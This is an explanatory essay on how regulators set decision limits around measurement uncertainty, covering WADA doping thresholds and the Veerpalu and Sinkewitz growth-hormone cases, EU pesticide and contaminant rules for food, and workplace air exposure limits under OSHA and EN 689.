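If laboratories used their own uncertainty figures to set decision limits, a reading of 170 would be positive in the first two laboratories and negative in the third. This would be hard to defend, because athletes don't choose where their samples go. Using their own figures would also reward carelessness, because a laboratory that let its uncertainty grow would get a higher decision limit and have fewer positives to defend in court. With the fixed maximum, a less precise laboratory has the same decision limit but produces more false positives and false negatives. If its uncertainty exceeds the maximum, it fails WADA's standard.

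WADA accepts missing some athletes who are over the threshold so that every laboratory can use the same decision limit. The best laboratory could prove that an athlete at 170 is over the threshold, but as the column for 170 shows, it reports such athletes only 2% of the time because it must wait for a reading above 180. This seems a small loss for cannabis, but it would be a larger one for a drug whose effect increases steeply just above the threshold.

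The shared limit guarantees that two athletes with the same reading get the same decision, although it doesn't make the athlete's chances identical, as the same column shows.

### Growth hormone and the Veerpalu case

Growth hormone is harder to test for because the body also makes it. The natural hormone is a mixture of several forms, while the manufactured drug contains only one, so an injection raises the ratio of that form to the rest. WADA's test measures this ratio with two kits that use different antibodies. In 2010 WADA set the decision limits at 1.81 for kit 1 and 1.68 for kit 2. It said that no more than one clean athlete in 10,000 would exceed these values. The main uncertainty is how much the ratio varies between clean people, which WADA had to estimate from samples.

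Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier with two Olympic gold medals, gave blood in January 2011. The blood was split into an A sample and a B sample. The A sample had ratios of 2.62 and 3.07 on the two kits, and the B sample had 2.73 and 2.00. A violation required all four readings to exceed the limits, and they did. The International Ski Federation banned him for three years, and he appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

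The outcome of the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation* depended on who had to prove what. The federation argued that the laboratory's accreditation put the burden on the athlete. The panel accepted this only for the laboratory's procedures, which it presumed had been followed correctly unless Veerpalu showed otherwise. The federation still had to prove to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction" that the test itself, including its decision limits, was reliable. This standard is higher than the balance of probabilities and lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

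The federation proved that the method worked. It failed on the limits, and the panel gave three reasons.

The small sample was probably the most serious problem. In its first study, WADA had found higher ratios in African than in Caucasian athletes, so it based the limits on the African group to be safe. That group contained 45 men for kit 1 and 48 for kit 2. The highest of 45 readings roughly estimates the level that one man in 45 exceeds, but the level that one in 10,000 exceeds has to be extrapolated from an assumed distribution. A follow-up study added only 38 samples for kit 2. When WADA published the limits, it had a total of 142 relevant male samples for that kit.

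The choice of distribution was another problem. WADA's experts first told the panel that the calculations used a lognormal distribution. The federation explained only after a second round of written questions that WADA had switched to a gamma distribution for the follow-up studies, because the lognormal no longer fitted. The switch was statistically reasonable, but it appeared to the panel that the new data would have produced significantly higher limits with the lognormal. The panel could hardly treat those studies as confirming the old limits when the agreement depended on changing the distribution.

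Finally, WADA had left some samples out of its data, including ones it considered suspicious. Excluding suspicious samples is sensible if the athletes had doped, but if they hadn't, it is circular, because removing the highest natural ratios lowers the limit. The panel couldn't tell which samples WADA had excluded or why, and it recommended documenting every future exclusion and the reason for it.

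In March 2013 the panel overturned the ban. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's release, *CAS declares the testing method for the detection of human growth hormone* (2013), acknowledged that many factors suggested Veerpalu had taken growth hormone. But the panel found that nobody had shown the limits to be right, though it did not find them wrong, and it gave the athlete the benefit of that doubt as well.

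Scientists can build this kind of doubt into the limit. *Statistical methodology for age-adjustment of the GH-2000 score detecting growth hormone misuse* describes decision limits with an extra term for sample size, for a second growth-hormone test that combines two blood markers into a score. In one version, based on 947 athletes, the limit is 11.34, including 0.19 for this term. The term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of athletes, so with 45 athletes it would have been about 0.86.

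### Why Sinkewitz lost

Patrick Sinkewitz, a German cyclist, gave blood a month after Veerpalu. A German tribunal acquitted him in 2012 because it too doubted the limits. The German anti-doping agency appealed, and in February 2014 a different panel banned him for eight years because this was his second offence.

Sinkewitz's lowest reading on kit 2 was 2.34, compared with Veerpalu's 2.00. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Eight year suspension imposed on Patrick Sinkewitz* (2014), which announced the decision, stressed that this was not a "borderline situation" that might give the athlete the benefit of uncertainty. The award itself swaps the two kits' limits, so it compares Veerpalu's 2.00 with 1.81 instead of the correct 1.68. Veerpalu was 0.32 over the correct limit and Sinkewitz was 0.66 over.

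WADA had published its growth-hormone limits in guidelines, which were not binding under the Code. In *CAS 2012/A/2857 Nationale Anti-Doping Agentur v. Patrick Sinkewitz*, the Court of Arbitration for Sport panel concluded that the limits were only advice to laboratories about which results to report, and that a ratio below them could still be a violation. The prosecution could therefore prove doping by any reliable means, whether or not the limits were sound.

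It did so mainly with expert witnesses, whom the panel asked to judge the ratios as if no limits existed. Six of those called by the prosecution testified that the readings clearly showed doping. The defence experts replied that the data were too poor to exclude a false positive. One of them, the statistician Werner Pitsch, added that WADA had ignored the test's predictive value, which is the share of positive results that come from athletes who doped.

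Pitsch's point is fair, and the figures in the case allow a rough answer. Laboratories had done about 21,000 of these tests by March 2013 and reported 13 positives. If one clean athlete in 10,000 exceeded the limits, about two of the 13 would be false. This is an upper estimate, because a clean athlete would have to exceed both limits. It also averages over all positives, including those just over the limits, so the risk should be much smaller for a reading as high as Sinkewitz's.

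The panel also had evidence that the earlier one lacked. After the Veerpalu award, WADA commissioned statisticians at McGill University in Montreal to recalculate the limits from 21,943 measurements by 30 laboratories. They confirmed the limit of 1.81 for kit 1 but raised the limit for kit 2 from 1.68 to 1.87. Their best estimates for kit 2 were between 1.67 and 1.77, and the new limit was the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around the most cautious of these. WADA had in effect added a guard band for its own statistical uncertainty.

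The doubts in Veerpalu's case had some basis, since the limit for kit 2 had included too little allowance. But all four of his readings would also have exceeded the new limits, the lowest by only 0.13, so he was probably cleared of a breach he had committed. Still, the limits might never have been recalculated if the federation had won.

The reasoning in the two awards is hard to reconcile. If decision limits are only advice to laboratories, it is unclear why the federation in the first case had to prove them. The 2015 edition of the Code partly settled the matter in WADA's favour by requiring courts to presume that a decision limit is scientifically valid if WADA approved it after scientific consultation and peer review. An athlete who challenges the limit has to rebut that presumption.

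### Strict liability beside a generous margin

WADA gives athletes the benefit of the doubt on measurement but not on fault. Under *strict liability*, an athlete commits a violation by having the substance in the body, whatever the reason. Intention and carelessness affect only the length of the ban. National law can contain the same rule. French Business Law's *Article R232-43 of the French Sports Code* gives the French version, under which any quantity is a violation unless WADA has set a decision limit.

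The Australian swimmer Shayna Jack tested positive in June 2019 for ligandrol, a muscle-building drug with no threshold or reporting level. An expert called the amount "pharmacologically irrelevant", and a hair test Jack paid for found no sign of long-term use. She persuaded the Court of Arbitration for Sport that she had not taken the drug intentionally, which reduced her ban from four years to two, but she still missed the Tokyo Olympics. To reduce the ban further, she would have had to show how the ligandrol got into her body, and she never found the source.

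Jack had to account for a trace that could have come from a gym or a public toilet, while a cannabis user with a reading of 170 doesn't have to explain anything. No measurement rule would have helped her, because the laboratory made no error. A guard band protects athletes from laboratory mistakes but not from contamination. She was over a limit that was effectively zero, so the finding was not wrongful in the metrologist's sense, though it was unfair if she was telling the truth.

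### Limits introduced piecemeal

Duffy and colleagues argue that WADA has added its limits piecemeal and often without giving reasons. Asthma drugs are their clearest example. Salbutamol and formoterol are threshold substances with decision limits, while salmeterol is a non-threshold substance with a reporting level. Duffy and colleagues could not find a WADA document that explains the difference.

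Their other case concerns another Australian swimmer, Brenton Rickard. In 2020 the International Olympic Committee told him that a new analysis of his sample from the 2012 London Games had found 6 ng/ml of furosemide, a diuretic that can hide other drugs by diluting the urine. In 2012 laboratories only had to be able to detect diuretics at concentrations of 250 ng/ml or more, about 40 times the amount found in his sample. Rickard believed the source was a contaminated over-the-counter medicine. His teammates stood to lose their relay bronze medal along with him.

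In 2021 WADA set a reporting level of 20 ng/ml for furosemide and five other diuretics, explaining that smaller amounts could not mask anything. The Olympic committee dropped its case against Rickard that August. By then he had spent about $50,000 on lawyers and lost his job with the Australian Swimmers Association.

His explanation was plausible. *Generic Pharmaceuticals as a Source of Diuretic Contamination in Athletes* (Eichner, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes nine positive tests that contaminated generic medicines could explain. The contamination was within the limits that American regulators set for manufacturers, so a pill can be legal to sell and still cause a positive test. Most of the researchers worked for the US Anti-Doping Agency, which prosecutes athletes, and they too supported a reporting level for diuretics.

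Duffy and colleagues want WADA to review every substance on the prohibited list and decide whether it needs a limit. Because some athletes would take small doses to stay below a limit, they suggest that laboratories could report low results as "atypical", which would lead to an investigation and more testing but no automatic charge. This would work for diuretics, because WADA knows how much is needed to mask another drug. A limit for ligandrol is harder to set, because a trace could come from accidental contact or from the last days of a deliberate course, and scientists don't yet know enough to choose a number that separates the two.

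WADA has accepted part of the criticism. It set up a working group on contaminants, and in 2021 it acknowledged that adjusting limits was an appropriate response to contamination from meat and diuretics. Its newer technical letters usually give reasons. The 2022 rules put the reporting levels into one table and, according to LawInSport's *WADA releases four laboratory technical documents for 2022*, added levels for growth promoters and several other groups.

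WADA still proceeds substance by substance. WADA (2025) announced a new technical letter on how laboratories should analyse and report clomiphene, a fertility drug, from 1 January 2026. Athletes have little power to speed this up, since under the Code they cannot challenge WADA's decision on whether a substance gets a reporting level or how high that level is.

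## Contaminant and pesticide limits in food

Food authorities, like anti-doping authorities, have to show that someone exceeded a limit, and the regulated party gets the benefit of the doubt. But leniency in food control lets contaminated food reach people who know nothing about it, rather than denying other athletes a fair race. The European Union still gives sellers the benefit of the doubt for nearly everything it limits in food, from mercury in fish to mould toxins in nuts. For most pesticides, the allowance for measurement uncertainty is so large that authorities act only when a reading is more than twice the legal limit.

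### From a sample to a rejected lot

An inspector takes portions from different places in a lot (a batch of goods delivered together) and sends a mixture of them to an official laboratory. The laboratory usually adjusts its reading twice before comparing it with the limit.

The laboratory first corrects for *recovery*. A chemist normally has to extract a toxin from food to measure it, and some stays behind. The laboratory estimates the loss by adding a known amount of the toxin to a clean sample and measuring how much comes back. If 80% comes back, it divides its results by 0.8. Metals often need no extraction, so a laboratory can skip this correction if it has shown that its method is unbiased.

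Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 333/2007* (2007), which covers metals and contaminants that form during processing, a food lot fails only if the result exceeds the maximum level "beyond reasonable doubt". The same phrase appears in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2782* (2023), which covers mycotoxins, the toxins that moulds produce. There it means that the corrected result, minus the expanded uncertainty of the analysis, is still above the maximum level.

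Suppose the maximum level is 10 micrograms per kilogram (µg/kg), the instrument gives 10.4, and the method recovers 80% of the contaminant. The corrected result is 13.0. If the expanded uncertainty is 20%, the laboratory subtracts 2.6, which leaves 10.4, and the lot fails. Without the recovery correction, the laboratory would have subtracted 2.1 from 10.4 and passed the lot at 8.3. The correction removes a known error that favours the seller, so the seller gets the benefit of the doubt only for the uncertainty that remains.

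"Beyond reasonable doubt" is the standard of the criminal courts, but in food testing a coverage factor of 2 sets it fairly low, at about 97.5% confidence, or one wrongful finding in 40 for a sample right at the limit. British laboratories deduct enough from a driver's blood result to reduce that risk to about one in 740. Losing a batch of pistachios is less serious than losing a driving licence, so a lower standard for food seems reasonable.

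The deduction for measurement uncertainty is no smaller for vulnerable consumers. The Dutch food safety authority, NVWA, fines a seller over pesticide residues in medical food for infants only if the result minus the uncertainty exceeds the limit. Lawmakers protect infants by setting lower limits for their food, without changing the decision rule.

Some food and feed limits already include an allowance for measurement error, as Germany's alcohol limit for drivers does. Dundee City Council, which runs a public laboratory in Scotland, deducts nothing for uncertainty when it measures certain constituents of animal feed, because the legal tolerances already cover analytical error. For certain feed additives, the tolerances cover only variation in manufacturing, so the laboratory does take uncertainty into account. An analyst has to know whether each limit already includes an allowance for measurement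 error, because otherwise the seller could receive it twice or not at all.

### The 50% default for pesticides

Official laboratories test many kinds of food for hundreds of pesticides, and each combination of pesticide and food has its own measurement uncertainty. European Commission guidance SANTE/11312/2021 replaces these with a single default expanded uncertainty of 50%. The figure comes from proficiency tests, in which many laboratories analyse the same material, and it generally covers the differences between European laboratories. A laboratory may use the default only if it has shown that its own uncertainty is smaller. As with WADA's decision limits, two lots with the same reading then get the same decision wherever they are tested.

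If the limit is 1.0 mg/kg and the result is 1.9, the laboratory subtracts half of the result, which leaves 0.95, so it has not proved a breach. If the result is 2.2, it subtracts 1.1, and the remaining 1.1 is over the limit. A result must exceed 2.0 to prove a breach, so the guard band is as wide as the limit.

A 50% allowance produces a 100% guard band because the laboratory takes 50% of the result, so the allowance grows with the result. If the laboratory took 50% of the limit instead, the decision limit would be 1.5 times the legal limit.

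The guidance also lets a laboratory leave a method's bias uncorrected if the bias averages less than 20%. Suppose the limit is 1 mg/kg, a lot contains 2.4 mg/kg of a pesticide, and the method recovers 82% of it. The expected reading is 1.97 mg/kg, which the 50% deduction reduces to 0.98 mg/kg. A lot at 2.4 times the limit can therefore pass even without random measurement error.

The default has so far been guidance, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/765* (2026) makes it binding from 1 January 2027, except for copper. For copper the figure is 20%, so the decision limit is 1.25 times the legal limit. Laboratories must also confirm any result above the legal limit with an independent second analysis.

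Residues that could harm someone quickly are an exception. For many pesticides, toxicologists set an *acute reference dose*, the amount a person can eat within a day without appreciable risk. If a residue could take a consumer over that dose, the authority may use the laboratory's own smaller uncertainty, a lower confidence level, or both. If the laboratory's own uncertainty is 30%, a result of 1.9 becomes 1.33 after the deduction, and the lot that passed under the default fails.

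Unlike the traffic and doping rules, this one bases the size of the allowance on the danger. But the adjustment is optional (the wording is "may"), so two countries could treat the same dangerous residue differently.

### When a company tests its own goods

A food company that tests its own products is usually advised to treat the same uncertainty in the opposite way. Zurich's official food laboratory, the Kantonales Labor Zürich, explains why in *Konformitätsbeurteilung unter Berücksichtigung der Messunsicherheit* (2021), using the example of swordfish, which has a mercury limit of 1 mg/kg. If the expanded uncertainty is 0.2 mg/kg, the authority does not object to a fish measured at 0.9 or 1.1 mg/kg, because either could be within the limit.

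Swiss sellers must make sure that their goods comply, and a reading of 0.9 doesn't establish that the fish does, because the true value could be 1.1. The seller therefore has to investigate further, and can be sure the fish complies only if the result plus the uncertainty is below 1. If the reading is 1.1, the authority can order more samples.

The British food research company Campden BRI advises producers in *Uncertainty of measurement* to "play safe" when they judge their own results, even though enforcement officers are likely to give them the benefit of the doubt. It expects producers to treat a reading just under the limit as a failure, because such a reading would add little to a due diligence defence, in which a company argues that it took proper care. The German Chemical Society (GDCh, 2018) advises laboratories to warn the customer whenever a result is below the limit but not securely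 below it.

An inspector who claims a breach subtracts the measurement uncertainty from the reading, and a company that claims compliance adds it, as under the engineering standard ISO 14253-1. For pesticides, the two decision limits are far apart. The table shows the readings above which a batch fails when the legal limit is 1.0 mg/kg.

| Who decides, and how | Lot fails above |
|---|---|
| Company that adds the 50% default to its result | 0.67 |
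| Direct comparison with the limit | 1.0 |
| Official check for copper, 20% default | 1.25 |
| Official check for acute risk, with the laboratory's own uncertainty of 30% | 1.43 |
| Official check, 50% default | 2.0 |

For readings between 0.67 and 2.0, a threefold range, the company can't prove that the lot complies and the authority can't prove that it doesn't.

Many companies don't follow the cautious advice. According to Intertek's *Measurement Uncertainty and Decision Rules* (2026), the standard rule for customers of a commercial food laboratory in Bremen is to ignore the uncertainty and compare the result directly with the limit. Dutch companies long had to do the same in their own checks for contaminants, although government inspectors deducted the uncertainty, according to *Transfer chemicals from feed to food* (2026) by the Dutch public health institute RIVM.

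NVWA changed this on 1 April 2026, after a 2024 amendment to the EU regulation on metals. Companies may now deduct the measurement uncertainty from their own results for food, as the inspectors do. European Commission staff have drafted a similar rule for mould and plant toxins, under which companies would judge their own lots by the official test. The draft, *Requirements for sampling and methods of analysis for autocontrols*, is preliminary, and the Commission has not endorsed it.

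A decent argument for the Dutch change is that the old rule put companies that tested at a disadvantage. If a company's own test put a batch slightly over the limit, it had to hold back goods that an inspector would have passed, while a competitor that never tested could sell them. But the new rule drops the principle that the claimant bears the doubt, so a company can now sell a batch that its own test suggests is probably over the limit. Inspectors check only a small share of what is on sale, so the rule for companies' own tests may affect what people eat more than the rule for inspectors does.

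### One sample for an uneven lot

These deductions concern the analysis, but the laboratory's sample may also differ from the rest of the lot. For some contaminants this is the larger problem. Mould grows in patches, so most nuts in a lot contain no toxin and a few contain a great deal. In the recitals to its older mycotoxin rules, the European Commission described the toxins as "very heterogeneously distributed" and sampling as crucial to the precision of the result.

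As a simplified example, suppose a 25-tonne lot of pistachios is subject to a toxin limit of 10 µg/kg. Each nut weighs 1 gram, and one nut in 20,000 contains 400 µg of toxin while the others contain none. The lot averages 20 µg/kg, twice the limit. A 20 kg sample contains 20,000 nuts, so on average it includes one contaminated nut. But there is a 37% chance that it includes none, and then the lot passes however accurate the laboratory is.

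A lawful lot can also fail the test. If only one nut in 80,000 is bad, the lot averages 5 µg/kg, which is within the limit, but there is a 22% chance that the sample contains at least one bad nut. A single bad nut puts the reading so far above the limit that no reasonable deduction for analytical error would bring it back under.

EU law deals with this by prescribing how inspectors take the sample. For a large lot of nuts, they collect 100 portions of about 200 grams from different places. They mix the portions and normally divide them into two 10 kg samples, which the laboratory grinds and analyses separately. A lot that is ready for consumers fails if either sample fails. In the example, a single bad nut would give 40 µg/kg in one sample and nothing in the other, so the lot would fail. If a processor is still going to sort the nuts, the laboratory uses the average of the two samples, because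 sorting should remove some of the bad ones.

The seller gets the benefit of the doubt about the chemical analysis, but the rule for nuts sold to consumers puts some of the doubt about sampling on the seller. Analysing two samples and rejecting the lot if either one fails catches more bad lots but also rejects more good ones. The "beyond reasonable doubt" standard applies to the material the laboratory ground up, and the laboratory knows much less about the other 24,980 kg.

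For pesticides, the Commission handles the same gap by definition. The 2026 regulation applies the limit to the sample the laboratory analyses and treats the result as representative of the entire lot. For melons, that sample can be as few as three fruits. The rule resembles Alaska's decision to treat a breath-test result as the offence, but it is easier to defend because pesticides are usually spread more evenly than mould and nobody can analyse every melon.

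### Veterinary drugs and detection capability

In Commission Implementing Regulation 2021/808, the EU sets error rates for tests for veterinary drug residues in meat, milk, eggs and honey, and lets each laboratory work out its own decision limit. For an authorised drug, the chance of wrongly declaring a sample at the legal limit non-compliant may be at most 5%.

Suppose the limit for an antibiotic is 100 µg/kg and the laboratory's standard uncertainty at that level is 10 µg/kg. The decision limit is then 100 + 1.64 × 10 = 116.4 µg/kg. Unlike the pesticide rule, this calculation uses the uncertainty at the limit.

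A banned drug has no permitted level, so the question is whether the drug is present at all, and the chance of a wrongful finding may be at most 1%. Authorities need more certainty for these more dangerous substances because a positive result amounts to an accusation of illegal treatment. Consumers lose little protection as a result, since the decision limit is close to zero anyway. If clean samples vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 µg/kg, lowering the allowed chance of a wrongful finding from 5% to 1% raises the decision limit from about 0.03 to 0.05 µg/kg.

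The same regulation also limits how often tests miss breaches. A laboratory usually starts with a quick, cheap screening test, whose *detection capability* is the concentration it catches with at least 95% certainty. For an authorised drug, that concentration must not exceed the legal limit. If the screening test also has a standard uncertainty of 10, it has to flag any result above about 83.6 to catch 95% of samples at the legal limit of 100.

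A sample at 95 might then fail the screening test and pass the confirmatory one. The seller gets the benefit of the doubt when the consequence is a rejected lot, but not when the only consequence is another test. Mycotoxin laboratories may work this way too. Under the European Commission's rules, a screening test should wrongly clear at most 5% of samples at the level of concern, and a flagged sample is only "suspect" until a full analysis. This requires extra laboratory work, which is a much smaller burden than wrongly accepting or rejecting a lot.

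### The Codex dispute and trade

Most countries outside the EU are free to choose another rule. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, founded by two United Nations agencies to set international food standards, has limits for many contaminants and residues but has never prescribed one way of judging results near them. Its procedural manual calls for an allowance for measurement uncertainty, except possibly for direct health hazards such as pathogens, but doesn't specify how large the allowance should be.

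In the early 2000s, Codex's committee on analysis and sampling took up the question of how to treat results near a legal limit. Its guidelines on measurement uncertainty date from 2004 and were revised in 2021, but they still leave that decision to whatever rules the parties have agreed on.

Agreement is hard because every possible rule favours somebody. If Codex told importing countries to deduct measurement uncertainty from their results, it would raise the effective limit and help exporters, whereas a rule to compare results directly with the limit would make exporters lose some lawful lots. A separate deduction could also allow for the same error twice, because sampling plans already divide the risk of error between buyer and seller.

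Exporters face uncertainty about the rule as well as the measurement. A batch of fruit that reads 1.4 against a pesticide limit of 1.0 passes an official check in the EU but fails in any country that compares the result directly with the limit. If the standard uncertainty is 25% of the true value, an exporter who wants to pass a direct comparison 95% of the time needs fruit with a true level no higher than about 0.71. An exporter who doesn't know where the fruit will end up has to aim for that level, even if the eventual buyer deducts 50% from the reading.

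Trade in shrimp shows what can happen when countries share no decision limit. The antibiotic chloramphenicol causes a fatal blood disorder in rare cases, and neither the EU nor Codex had set a permitted level for it. In practice, the limit in Europe was the lowest amount a given laboratory could detect. As instruments improved, European laboratories found traces in imported shrimp, and in January 2002 the EU suspended imports of most animal products from China, partly because of these findings.

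The ban also reflected wider faults that EU inspectors had found in China's residue controls, so better agreement on detection might not have prevented it. The EU responded to the measurement problem in 2003 by requiring every official laboratory to be able to detect 0.3 µg/kg of chloramphenicol, and it later made this the level at which authorities act. Since November 2022 the level has been 0.15 µg/kg. This is cruder than a full decision rule, but exporters know which number to stay below.

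### Whether the allowance doubles the limit

Critics of the 50% default object that it nearly doubles the legal limit for pesticides. The decision limit for readings is in fact exactly double the legal limit, but the chance that an official test catches a lot over the legal limit depends on the lot's true level. If laboratories' standard uncertainty is 25% of the true value, the test catches a lot at 1.5 times the legal limit only about 9% of the time, and a lot at twice the limit half the time. It catches 95% of lots only when the true level is about 3.4 times the limit.

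The usual reply is that limits already contain large safety factors. Toxicologists typically take the highest dose that did no harm to animals and divide it by 100 to set an acceptable intake for people. Pesticide limits are often lower still, because regulators base them on the residue that remains when farmers follow the instructions, and then check that this residue is safe. A result of 1.9 against a limit of 1.0 usually means that the farmer didn't follow the instructions, and the food is rarely dangerous.

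That reply is a good answer about safety for most pesticides, but it doesn't answer the complaint about enforcement. If the limit is meant to check that farmers follow the instructions, a test that misses nine in ten lots at 1.5 times the limit does this badly. The reply also counts part of the safety factor twice. Toxicologists divide by 100 because people may be more sensitive than animals and some people more sensitive than others. If laboratory error uses up part of that factor, less is left to cover those differences.

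The reply is weaker for contaminants. Regulators often set those limits as low as producers can reasonably achieve, because nobody can remove the substance entirely. Some people's intake of dioxins is already at or above the level toxicologists consider acceptable, which leaves no safety margin to cover a laboratory's deduction. Genotoxic carcinogens, which cause cancer by damaging DNA, may have no safe level at all, and EU countries have disagreed about whether to take measurement uncertainty into account for them. The deductions for contaminants are often smaller than 50%, because laboratories use their own uncertainty figures.

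Such a large pesticide allowance is also hard to justify. The European Commission says its rule gives at least 97.5% confidence that the limit has been breached, which means a lot exactly at the limit should fail at most one test in 40. Suppose the limit is 1.0 and readings of such a lot vary with a standard deviation of 0.25. A reading above 2.0 is then four standard deviations too high, which happens about once in 30,000 tests. Errors at low concentrations tend to be skewed upwards, so the real rate is probably higher, but it should still be far below one in 40.

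The gap arises because the pesticide rule uses the uncertainty at a reading of 2.0, which is twice the uncertainty for a lot at 1.0. The method for veterinary drugs would set the decision limit at about 1.5 for 97.5% confidence. That would halve the guard band and still give sellers the protection the Commission says it intends. Official tests would then catch about half of the lots at 1.5 times the legal limit, instead of one in eleven.

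## Exposure limits in the workplace

Employers in most countries must keep harmful dusts, gases and vapours in workplace air below legal limits, which usually apply to a worker's average exposure over an eight-hour shift. To check exposure, an inspector or the employer clips a small pump to the worker to draw air from near the nose and mouth through a filter or tube, which a laboratory then analyses. As with food, inspectors subtract the measurement uncertainty from their results, and careful employers add it to theirs. Some results near the limit therefore prove neither a violation nor compliance. American inspectors may take no action on such a result, while an employer who follows the European standard has to keep measuring until the workplace passes or fails.

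### Three zones around one limit

Leidel, Busch and Lynch (1977) set out the American approach in *Occupational Exposure Sampling Strategy Manual*, written for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research body. They imagine an inspector who measures 105 parts per million (ppm) against a limit of 100 and issues a citation, a formal notice of violation. A lawyer asks whether the measurements prove that the exposure was over the limit. An inspector who understood sampling would have to answer that they do legally, but that he doesn't know whether the exposure was actually over the limit.

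The manual uses two bounds. One can be 95% confident that the true average is above the lower bound, and 95% confident that it is below the upper bound. If the lower bound is above the limit, the result shows noncompliance. If the upper bound is at or below the limit, it shows compliance. Every other result is a "possible overexposure", much like a result in the uncertainty zone of the engineering standard ISO 14253-1. Inspectors should use the lower bound, which places the burden of proof on the government, and employers should use the upper bound to make sure their workers are safe.

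In one of the manual's examples, the limit for isoamyl alcohol is 100 ppm. Three tubes, worn one after another, give 90 ppm over 150 minutes, 140 ppm over 100 minutes and 110 ppm over 230 minutes. The time-weighted average is 110 ppm. The method has a standard uncertainty of 8%, but the random errors in the three tubes partly cancel, so the deduction for uncertainty is only 8 ppm. The lower bound is therefore 102 ppm, which is above the limit and proves a breach.

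If the inspector had used one tube for the whole shift instead of three in succession and got the same 110 ppm, the deduction would have been 13 ppm. The lower bound would then have been 97 ppm, making the overexposure possible rather than proven.

### OSHA's sampling and analytical error

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, still uses this method in its Technical Manual, last updated in September 2023. The inspector divides the eight-hour average by the limit to get a ratio called the severity. With each result, the laboratory supplies a *sampling and analytical error* (SAE), a margin for one-sided 95% confidence. OSHA finds a violation only if the severity minus the SAE is above 1. With an SAE of 0.13, a reading must be more than 13% over the limit for OSHA to find a violation, and at least 13% under it for OSHA to rule one out.

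Other parts of the procedure also help the employer. Inspectors count unsampled time as time without exposure. If the pump's flow rate changed during the shift, OSHA points out that using the higher of the two calibration rates gives the lowest result. An inspector who forgets to record the temperature and pressure for a sampler that works without a pump faces a larger uncertainty, and so needs a higher reading to support a citation. The choice of workers works against the employer, however, because inspectors choose those who are likely to have the highest exposures.

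When a result is a possible overexposure, the inspector may sample again, depending on how serious the hazard is and whether other citations are pending. If nobody resamples, or the new result is no clearer, the inspector can tell the employer and the workers' representative that workers may be overexposed but that there is too little evidence to document it. OSHA encourages but does not require the employer to reduce the exposure or measure further. The Government of Canada's *Occupational chemical agent compliance sampling guideline* uses the lower bound in the same way when a result is slightly over the limit.

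Employers' use of the upper bound was always voluntary. The regulations proposed in the 1970s relied instead on an *action level* of half the limit. If a worker's measured exposure fell between the action level and the limit, the employer would have had to measure again at least every two months, and could stop only after two results below the action level, taken at least a week apart. NIOSH chose a much wider guard band than laboratory error would justify to account for a larger source of uncertainty.

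### Why one shift is weak evidence

Exposure changes from day to day even when everyone does the same job, because somebody opens a door, a filter clogs, or a worker stands closer to the source. Leidel and colleagues found that this variation often exceeds the random error of sampling and analysis by a factor of 10 to 20. Each shift has its own true value, so even a perfect measurement of Tuesday's exposure gives little information about Thursday's.

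Exposures usually follow a lognormal distribution, with many fairly low values and a few several times higher. Hygienists describe it by the geometric mean, which the exposure exceeds on half the shifts, and the geometric standard deviation, a factor that measures the spread. A geometric standard deviation of 2 is common, according to the Canadian guideline. At that value, the exposure on one shift in 20 is more than about three times the geometric mean.

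Suppose a worker's exposure has a geometric mean of half the limit and a geometric standard deviation of 2. The worker is then over the limit on 16% of shifts, so an inspector who arrives on a random day with a perfect instrument has a 16% chance of finding a breach. Deducting a sampling and analytical error of 0.13 lowers that chance to 12%. The result therefore depends much more on which day the inspector arrives than on the allowance for instrument error.

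This means that an inspection that finds no breach proves very little. It doesn't make OSHA's citations unfair, because the limit applies to each shift. An employer can also argue that a measurement over the limit was unrepresentative. In 1986, OSHA said that an employer who makes this argument about asbestos should produce a year of valid measurements for that worker, showing that chance would only rarely push a shift over the limit.

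Some researchers have proposed avoiding the problem by reading the limit as a long-term average, so that low days could offset high ones. Hewett (2007) objects in *Misinterpretation and Misuse of Exposure Limits* that this is far more lenient than the bodies that set the limits intended, and that an employer could use old low results to excuse current high ones. The objection is convincing for existing limits. If a worker's geometric mean exposure is exactly at the limit, half the shifts exceed it. *Cadmium Monitoring at the Workplace* reports that the geometric mean was over the industry's limit in only three of 211 groups of workers in 2021, but this does not show how often the other groups had shifts over the limit.

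As a compromise, hygienists usually accept that a few shifts may exceed the limit and test whether the 95th percentile, the exposure that only 5% of shifts exceed, is below it. The law generally still forbids any exposure above the limit, so this test is a professional convention for judging whether a workplace is under control.

A high percentile of exposure is hard to estimate from a few shifts. *Testing Compliance with Occupational Exposure Limits for Airborne Substances* (2022), by the British Occupational Hygiene Society and its Dutch counterpart, gives an example from a cotton mill. From 26 measurements, the best estimate of the 95th percentile was 1.38 mg/m³, with an upper 95% confidence bound of 1.98 mg/m³. From seven of them, picked at random, the estimate was 1.77 mg/m³ and the upper bound was 6.9 mg/m³.

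### EN 689 and the employer's burden

The European standard EN 689 is meant for employers to use "to demonstrate the compliance" with exposure limits (CEN, *Workplace exposure*, 2019). CEN, the European standards body, confirmed the standard in February 2024. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Workplace exposure* (2018), lists no directive or regulation behind it, so whether an employer must follow it depends on national rules.

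The employer first sorts workers into groups who do the same tasks in the same way with the same materials, and measures a few full shifts in each group. A group passes this preliminary test if three results are all below 10% of the limit, four are all below 15%, or five are all below 20%. It fails if any result is over the limit. If a group neither passes nor fails, the employer has to take more measurements.

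These fractions are low because three results are such weak evidence about the rare days when exposure is high. British inspectors' guidance from 2006 told employers that results below a third of the limit probably meant their controls were good enough. BOHS points out that results of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 against a limit of 1.0 would satisfy that advice, yet leave more than a 30% chance that at least one shift in 20 is over the limit.

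Once the employer has at least six measurements, it can move on to the statistical test summarised in *Assessment of exposure determinants and exposure levels by using stationary concentration measurements*. The group passes if the 70% upper confidence bound on its 95th percentile is below the limit, which means the employer must be 70% confident that fewer than 5% of exposures exceed the limit.

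To calculate U, the employer subtracts the logarithm of the geometric mean from the logarithm of the limit, then divides by the logarithm of the geometric standard deviation. U is the distance between a typical shift's exposure and the limit, in standard deviations on the logarithmic scale. If the employer knew the distribution exactly, a U of 1.645 would be enough. BOHS requires 2.035 with nine measurements and 1.917 with fifteen, and the excess over 1.645 is a guard band that allows for the small number of measurements.

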